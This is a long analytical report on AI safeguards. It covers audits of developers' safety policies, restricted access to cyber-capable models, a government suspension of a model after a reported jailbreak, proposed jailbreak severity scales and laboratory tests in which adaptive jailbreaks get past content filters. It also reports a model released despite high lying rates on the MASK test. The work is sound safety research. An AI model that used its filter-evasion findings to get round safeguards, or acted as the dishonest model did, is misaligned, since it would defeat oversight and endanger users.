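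A safeguard can be rated "deployable" and still offer little protection, as rate limits show. According to Ansari, Anthropic allows customers in its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those in its highest 4,000. Even a user in the lowest tier can make 100 attempts in two minutes. Vendors use these limits for billing and for sharing out computing capacity as well as for preventing abuse. To stop a persistent user, they have to rely mainly on suspending accounts.

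In the second half of the analysis, Ansari examines who could defeat each control. There are four kinds of opponent: the developer, a business that deploys the model, an ordinary user, and someone who retrains the model. Each can have low, medium or high resources, which makes 12 combinations. Ansari rates output filters adequate in only two of them, against a user or a deploying business with few resources. The filters are partial in five others and inadequate in the remaining five. Of all 20 controls, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with medium resources and three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines.

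These ratings are judgements based on documents and published research, and the study did not test the products by attacking them. Some of the scoring rules are debatable. Where vendors' designs differ, the rating usually assumes the strongest one, which overstates how well the weaker vendors' products are protected. Ratings of protection against people who retrain a model give no credit for filters on the provider's platform, although a separate filter can keep working after the model is retrained. These choices affect the exact counts, but probably not the overall pattern that filters stop casual misuse and do less against well-resourced opponents.

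### Companies' plans for dangerous capabilities

Many controls in vendors' manuals apply whatever the model can do, but several large developers have also published policies that tie stronger safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of them. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, so at least eight of those 20 had none on its list.

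A typical policy is a conditional promise. OpenAI's, for example, defines a "High" level of biological and chemical capability, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. If tests show that a model has reached that level, OpenAI has promised not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

All 12 policies describe safeguards for deployed models, and all except the South Korean company Naver's cover the security of model weights. Fewer include the conditions that would give these promises force. Nine define capability thresholds, nine specify when the company would hold back a model, and eight specify when it would stop developing one. Only seven commit the company to tests that bring out a model's full abilities. This matters because a company that tests less thoroughly may never discover that its model has passed a threshold.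 The policies of xAI and the start-up Magic define thresholds but, by METR's count, do not include this commitment.

Weight security also looks much better in the policies than in the White House study. Meta, Cohere and Nvidia all promise to secure their model weights in the policies that METR read, but all three scored zero on this in the study by Wang and colleagues. The companies may have improved, since the policies are up to a year newer than the evidence in the earlier study. The criteria also differed, because Wang and colleagues required evidence of a practice, while a policy can qualify with a statement of intent.

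The wording often gives the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI decides for itself when a risk is sufficiently small. xAI's document lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Microsoft says it prefers thresholds described in words to numerical ones because they are more flexible. That is a fair point in a young field, but such thresholds make it harder for an outsider to say that a model has crossed one. METR quotes these passages and records which elements are present, but does not grade them.

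### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, results from existing safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

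The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. On safety frameworks, the area closest to METR's subject, grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute concludes that the published frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

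The next table combines the three audits for companies that appear in at least two of them. The middle column shows how many of nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, each company's policy contains.

| Company | Wang and colleagues, evidence to end of 2024 | METR, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 9 of 9 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 9 of 9 | C+ |
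| Google | 77% | 9 of 9 | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 9 of 9 | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 9 of 9 | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 8 of 9 | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 5 of 9 | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 4 of 9 | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 6 of 9 | F |

The audits agree fairly well on the order of the companies but not on how good the best ones are. Meta's and Anthropic's policies both contain every element on the checklist, yet Meta's grade on the index is more than a full point lower on a four-point scale. Some of the gap arises because the index also covers matters outside the policy, such as whistleblower protection. Another reason is that the index's expert panel can try to judge whether a threshold is careful or vague, which a checklist can't capture.

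Each expert on the panel decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't trace how the panel reached a C+. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025 and whether it took part in the institute's own survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or not replying to it, even though neither affects the company's filters.

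No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of far more capable AI. The Future of Life Institute mentions Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as one of several constructive efforts in this area, and reports that the panel found such efforts "entirely inadequate". That verdict may be right about the industry's plans for superhuman systems, but it provides very little evidence about whether the classifiers stop a user who wants help with a chemical weapon.

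The survey went to all nine companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Its 34 questions cover whistleblowing policies, outside testing before release, the internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. These topics concern what companies do rather than why they go without a safeguard. A company may score low in any of these audits because of cost, fear of losing customers, doubt that the safeguard works or some other reason, or because it never considered the safeguard. The audits therefore can't confirm or refute the economic explanations for slow adoption.

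### Unpublished safeguards and published ones that fail

Some safeguards never appear in a document that an auditor could read. For example, outside researchers and users uncovered Copilot's word list and ChatGPT's block on the name David Mayer. Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since an attacker who knows exactly what a filter looks for can more easily avoid it. A count of published measures will therefore tend to understate the number of safeguards in use.

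Other safeguards appear in the documents but work badly. An auditor who reads that Microsoft's standard filter covers self-harm would give the company credit for it, even though the filter missed the Cantonese expression. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use on the AILuminate safety benchmark, but that attempted jailbreaks made every model tested less safe. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models, so two companies could earn the same mark for having a filter even if one company's model were far easier to jailbreak.

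A documented safeguard may also be switched off. Ansari shows which filters vendors offer but does not measure how many business customers use them, or at what settings. Google's adjustable thresholds and OpenAI's optional classifier leave much of that decision to whoever builds the product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns buyers that the institute's grades do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

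These errors run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Document audits are most reliable for checking whether a company has made a public promise that others can hold it to, and are a poor guide to how hard its filters are to defeat.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

The law now requires some of the documents that these audits examine. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its most advanced models. The framework must describe the thresholds, set by the developer itself, at which a model would count as capable of contributing to a catastrophe. The passage therefore makes a company answerable for breaking its own rules, but does not prescribe a particular filter or a maximum attack success rate.

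The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. The duties under the Act are binding, but the Future of Life Institute classes the code among voluntary commitments because companies can choose whether to sign it.

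Ansari objects that the European threshold depends entirely on training. A developer might stay below it by using a smaller model and letting it do more computation on each request, which often improves results. The US government had a similar rule requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but has since revoked the executive order that contained it.

Federal AI policy in the United States now rests largely on promises. The 2023 commitments still stand, because nobody withdrew them when the government rescinded that order, and AI companies reached another voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, wrote after the 2026 congressional elections that a strong federal AI law would still be difficult to pass, partly because the president opposes binding rules and can veto them.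 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. METR counted all four among the eight companies with conditions for stopping, so its count may already be too high.

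The law could go further with existing technology. Ansari identifies seven controls that a national regulator could require directly because vendors already sell them, including output filters, account identity with request logs, rate limits and the power to suspend a customer. But the regulator would have to be specific, because a law that required only "output filtering" might be satisfied by either a filter that the vendor enforces on its own servers or a classifier that the customer can choose not to call.

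## Cases of restrictions imposed, disputed and withdrawn

Audits can show that a company has a safeguard, but not why the company adopted it. Individual decisions are better evidence of motive, because outsiders can see what happened just before each one, how the company defended it and who benefited. In 2026 AI companies and the US government made several such decisions in public, most of them about cybersecurity.

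### Models that can find software flaws

Requests to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an intruder can use, are dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) sets out a plan to consider the user's identity in handling them.

OpenAI published this plan on 5 February along with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was then its most capable at cyber work. It trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It warned that these measures might also hinder honest programmers. Individuals could reduce the interruptions by passing an automated identity check, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Even approved users may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

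In April OpenAI began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes additional tiers for users who give further evidence that they are genuine defenders. Users in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer security requests and to help analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI may limit access where it can't see what customers are doing, for example because they have arranged for it to keep none of their data. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

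OpenAI became stricter in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the higher of the two capability levels in its safety policy. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model soon but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

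According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government, companies in the trusted access programme, and people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't easily check its April promise to choose users by "clear, objective criteria", although publishing the names might make the testers targets for theft. Other users will get more refusals. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its protections may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

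Anthropic has limited access to its strongest cyber models, including Claude Mythos Preview. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, but adds that the latest models' results do not reflect a sudden jump in ability. In June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, has strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and it went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work.

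Anthropic later published what Fable 5's cyber filters should do for an ordinary user.

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
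| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, teaching | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk requests are part of security professionals' daily work, but it expects to block them until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. OpenAI's verified tiers are an attempt to limit access in this way.

The record suggests that rising capability was the main reason for these restrictions. OpenAI introduced the identity checks with the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. With the first model it classed as "Critical", it limited the best features to a small group. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Fortune reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, and vetted access gives those customers something the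 public can't buy. This motive can explain why OpenAI expanded a pilot to thousands of people within ten weeks, but it doesn't explain as easily why the company then withheld Astra's best features from most of them.

OpenAI also makes an argument about timing. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools. OpenAI had predicted in February that other companies would soon offer many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones. If so, limiting access can't keep these abilities from criminals permanently, and its value depends on how much defenders fix in the meantime.

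### Disputes over what a promise required

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own policy. The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rather than safeguards against misuse by customers.

OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that this classification required safeguards against misalignment under the company's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to capability levels. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

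OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended the misalignment safeguards to apply only to a model that also showed long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a long task without supervision. It added that it had no robust way to test for such autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's own summary of the policy counts somewhat against the company's reading of it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises to hold back a High-capability model until its safeguards are adequate, with no second condition about autonomy, though the summary may leave out details that are in the full policy. It also lists long-range autonomy among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing advanced tests. Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement may therefore never apply, because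 it depends on an ability the company can't reliably detect.

It is less clear why OpenAI went ahead. Gallagher, of The Midas Project, which tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies, sees a pattern of commitments being set aside when they conflict with a release. An honest misunderstanding of a badly drafted rule would look much the same from outside. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and no independent body could resolve the dispute before the release.

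Google had promised, in similar wording, to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Gemini 3 Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied and later said that Google had run additional ones. Google may have run these without publishing them.

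Clearer wording would help, but it is not enough. xAI's policy of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company justified this by saying that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had consisted of promises that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put a certain safeguard in place or pause. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment that any leading AI company had made. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the core commitment to pause when the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

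Two people from the company gave different reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, so the company had reason to hope that it had not. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

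Competition is a likelier cause than biased testing, because Anthropic gave up the pledge itself. If biased testing had been the whole problem, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Outside testers would not have reduced the disadvantage of pausing while rivals continued. Karnofsky's explanation also depends on competition, because the pressure came from that disadvantage. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

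Anthropic's conduct in June fits poorly with another possible explanation, that it had become less interested in safeguards. By its own account, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. It also set the filters to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. A company can keep selling a model whose filters annoy some customers, but it may lose the market if it pauses.

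Gallagher notes that the detailed promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were not legally binding, because the company had written a separate and much thinner document to satisfy California's law.

### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has none

Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has been that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI does not state the comparison, but presumably means more protective than the other developer's safeguards.

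A reasonable argument for this is that once criminals can do nearly as well with a rival's unrestricted model, OpenAI's filters delay them very little, while honest customers still put up with the false alarms.

The last condition should also stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, provided both follow it, because it requires a company to stay more protective than its rival. But the least careful developer can still influence how far the others relax their safeguards. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. The promised public acknowledgement is useful because it would at least tell outsiders when to ask for the evidence.

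### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models. The controls took effect immediately and required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

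The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Reports differ on how long the suspension lasted because it was 18 days until the controls were lifted and 19 until Fable 5 returned.

The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code demonstrating an exploit for one of them.

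Anthropic disputes that this was serious. It reports that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It also argues that the technique only unblocked requests in what it calls the safety margin. These requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic blocks them so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It therefore considers the help gained from a jailbreak that stays within the margin unlikely to be dangerous.

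The comparison with other models is good evidence that other tools could have found the particular flaws described in Amazon's report. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder tasks that no other public model could do. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but does not describe trying it on harder targets. The possibility that it would work on them mattered because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's cyber abilities.

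This is also Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in a low estimate. The account has some outside support. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which warns of the danger from jailbreaks, calls the finding "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

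Anthropic described the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work, but it still worked with the government to train a new classifier against it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the danger was as low as Anthropic estimated, blocking the technique was not worth the extra false alarms. The need to get its newest models back into service is a better explanation for the decision.

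The public record doesn't show why the government lifted the order. The new classifier may have satisfied officials, or they may have come to agree that the finding was minor. Anthropic's broader commitments may also have influenced them. The company promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint work. Anthropic presents these commitments partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, but Quartz (2026) reported them together with the lifting of the controls.

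### Two scales for the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and governments had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Raters consider how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker can find it.

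They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, however, they stop scoring immediately and rate it 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, when (in the example) no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

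The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware called the two proposals strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's. Raters give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
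|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

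The final rating, from low to critical, combines severity with likelihood, meaning how easily someone could find and use the jailbreak. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the result, because simply adding the scores can be misleading. A well-known trick that lets any novice carry out several kinds of attack, all already for sale on the black market, would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 out of 12, even though it hardly changes what attackers can do. A jailbreak that gave a skilled and wealthy attacker the model's full abilities against a single target could make a new attack possible, but it would score only 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3.

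Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals can already buy such attacks, so a jailbroken model that only helps with one gives them little. The score rises if the model makes a better attack than they could buy.

Measuring the danger a jailbreak adds beyond what other tools already allow is the right way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. But as those tools improve, the rating for an unchanged jailbreak falls, even if attackers still use it and do just as much damage. The Forum accepts that a 0 in 2026 may not mean the same as a 0 in 2028. It also stresses that companies should still deal with a jailbreak rated 0 through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

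A harder problem is that a gap in one model's safeguards is rated lower when other models' safeguards are weak too. In the June dispute, Anthropic named eight models that could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5, and five of them were its own. If every developer's filters let the same help through, each developer can point to the others' models, or to its own older ones, and rate its gap at 0. Each rating may correctly measure what fixing that one gap would achieve, but together the gaps still give attackers plenty of help.

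A shared scale would have made the argument in June easier to settle, though it would not have ended it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would probably have scored 0 for capability gain, while an official who thought the technique could do more would have scored it higher. Both would have known that they disagreed about capability gain, and could have tested the technique on harder tasks to find out who was right.

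AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need effective ways to report what they find. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for the company to review. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test its framework on different jailbreaks and take public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until then, according to Tom's Hardware.

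### Excluding users by nationality, country or ownership

The June order in effect blocked all users who were not American, and Anthropic could enforce it only by shutting out Americans as well. A developer typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and internet address, none of which reliably shows nationality. Even an identity check may not help, since a driving licence, unlike a passport, usually doesn't state nationality.

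Excluding a country is easier to enforce by the user's location than by the customer's ownership. Internet addresses give a rough location, and vendors already sell regional restrictions as a standard control, but users can hide their location, as people in Anthropic's biology cases tried to do. Ownership is harder to check because a company registered in a permitted country may belong to one in an excluded country, and the developer would have to discover this from corporate records. The developer may not even know who the customer is if the customer uses the model through another company's platform, where OpenAI says it may have less direct visibility into users and their purposes.

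Nationality was also an odd basis for a restriction meant to address the problem Amazon had found, since the bypass would presumably have worked equally well for an American criminal, whom the order did not cover. Officials may have believed that foreign attackers were the main danger. They may also have used export controls because that legal power could take effect at once. Anthropic's account doesn't include the government's reasoning.

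The order was easier to apply to Mythos 5, which had few users, all known to Anthropic. The government was able to approve a set of American organisations to use the model four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

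## Laboratory tests of filters and of capability removal

The dispute over Fable 5 centered on one bypass that outsiders could not examine. In a laboratory test, researchers choose the filter, the model and the inputs, so readers know what a result covers and other researchers can repeat it. Most of these tests use small open-weight models and filters that anyone can download or call through an API, so the results apply less directly to the custom filters around the strongest commercial models.

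### Attacks on a model with its filters on

Most published jailbreak tests attack a model without safety filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that such tests exaggerate the practical danger. They count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes both the prompt filter and the answer filter and produces a harmful answer. Their pipeline is still simpler than a real one because it has no identity checks or account suspensions.

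They tested five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. They paired each model with six filters and tried five broad classes of attack: automated optimisation, prompts written by another language model, disguise, function-based tasks and conversations over several turns. The test set had 417 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

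Most of the results are pass rates, meaning the share of prompts that neither the input check nor the output check caught. A pass rate can be higher than the attack success rate, because a prompt also passes if the model refuses it and the output filter finds nothing to block. On Llama 2, for example, 81% of the prompts from the function-based attack passed OpenAI's moderation filter, but the attack worked on only 19% of requests even without a filter, so at most 19% can have both passed the filter and worked.

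The pass rate is more informative when the attack nearly always works. One attack that uses a second language model succeeded on 98% of requests to Mistral-7B with no filter. Llama Guard let through 8% of the attack's prompts and OpenAI's filter let through 28%, so the attack's success rate fell to 6–8% with Llama Guard and 26–28% with OpenAI's filter.

These drops are large but have to be weighed against false positives, so Xin and colleagues also measured how the filters handled undisguised requests.

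| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.7 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter | 99% | 14% | 7.2 |

Prompt Guard flagged every request, harmless or not, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can recognize jailbreaks. This weakens one of Xin and colleagues' main conclusions, that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tried, since with Prompt Guard included, at least one filter also flags every harmless request. The conclusion still holds because o3 let through no more than 9% of prompts in any combination of attack and model. But o3 also flagged one in seven harmless requests and cost $9,600 per million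 conversations.

The false-positive rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. Some of their labels are also debatable. For example, one request labelled harmless asks how to access a cash machine remotely, which many companies would want their filter to block. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, set their filters' refusal rate on real conversations, most of which did not involve a dangerous subject.

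All these results are for attackers who ignore the filter. In a small follow-up, Xin and colleagues adapted one automated attack so that it kept trying until an answer also got past OpenAI's filter. The original attack succeeded 97.6% of the time without a filter and 28.4% of the time with it. The adapted attack succeeded 88.3% of the time with the filter in place.

They conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort a jailbreak takes. In this test, though, the average rose only from 2.0 rounds of automated rewriting to 3.4, which would hardly discourage anyone. The follow-up covered one attack, one small model and a filter that missed 23% of harmful requests even when they were undisguised, so a stricter filter might resist the attack better. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat the 28.4% figure, or the pass rates in the main experiment, as measures of a service's protection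 against someone who adapts.

### Old prompts and new ones

Researchers often test filters on public collections of prompts, which the people who train the filters can also download. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, examined how much this matters by adding unpublished prompts. Young tested ten publicly available filter models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. About 1,300 prompts came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

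Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. A community version of Llama Guard had the lowest, at 38.0%. That is barely better than allowing every prompt, which would score 35% because 510 of the prompts were harmless.

Every filter did worse on the new prompts. Young reports the change for nine of the ten filters, shown in the second and third columns below. The last two columns are estimates of how many harmful prompts each filter caught, calculated from Young's totals by assuming that each filter handled the ten harmless prompts in the new set as well as the other harmless ones.

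| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
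| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |

Young suspects that some developers trained their filters on the public prompts, a problem known as contamination. A filter trained on a prompt can recognise it without having learned what makes it harmful. Qwen3Guard's fall of 57.2 points is consistent with contamination, but Young acknowledges that the study can't prove it, and several other things could cause a fall.

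One reason accuracy fell is that the new set had a smaller share of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with about ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that rarely flags anything gets nearly all harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when they make up less of the test, even if it is no worse at spotting harm. This accounts for nearly all of the 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, but for none of Qwen3Guard's drop.

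The new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote them to hide the intent behind a plausible purpose, while many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, so even a filter with no contamination would probably do worse on the new ones. Some of them may not deserve to be blocked. One published example is a general question about protection against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), which a sensible filter could allow. The new set is also small, but its margin of error of about 8 points is too little to explain the largest drops.

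A researcher could separate contamination from difficulty by writing new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught 91% of those too, Young's new prompts were just harder. Until someone runs this test, the safest conclusion is that a filter's score on public prompts gives a buyer little information about how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

Young suggests choosing the filters whose performance drops least, which would favour Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B. This is poor advice, because a filter that guessed at random would show no drop. Those two filters wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts and caught only about half of the harmful ones.

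A filter's measured accuracy can depend as much on how a researcher runs it as on the prompts. Young tried seven sets of instructions on five of the filters. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard caught 96% of undisguised harmful requests, while Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 21.8% of all the harmful prompts in Young's study. Most of Young's prompts were jailbreaks, which are harder to catch, and the two teams may have used different versions of the filter. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a company should test a filter in its own service before relying on either figure.

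Young also found that two filters sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. An automated check for long, conversational replies flagged 13.6% of Nemotron Safety's responses and 11.1% of Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's. Users would see the harmful text only if the service passed on the filter's output, which a well-built service has no reason to do. The company must still decide how to handle a request that the filter answered instead of classifying, and the cautious choice is to block it.

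### Filters that miss the same attacks
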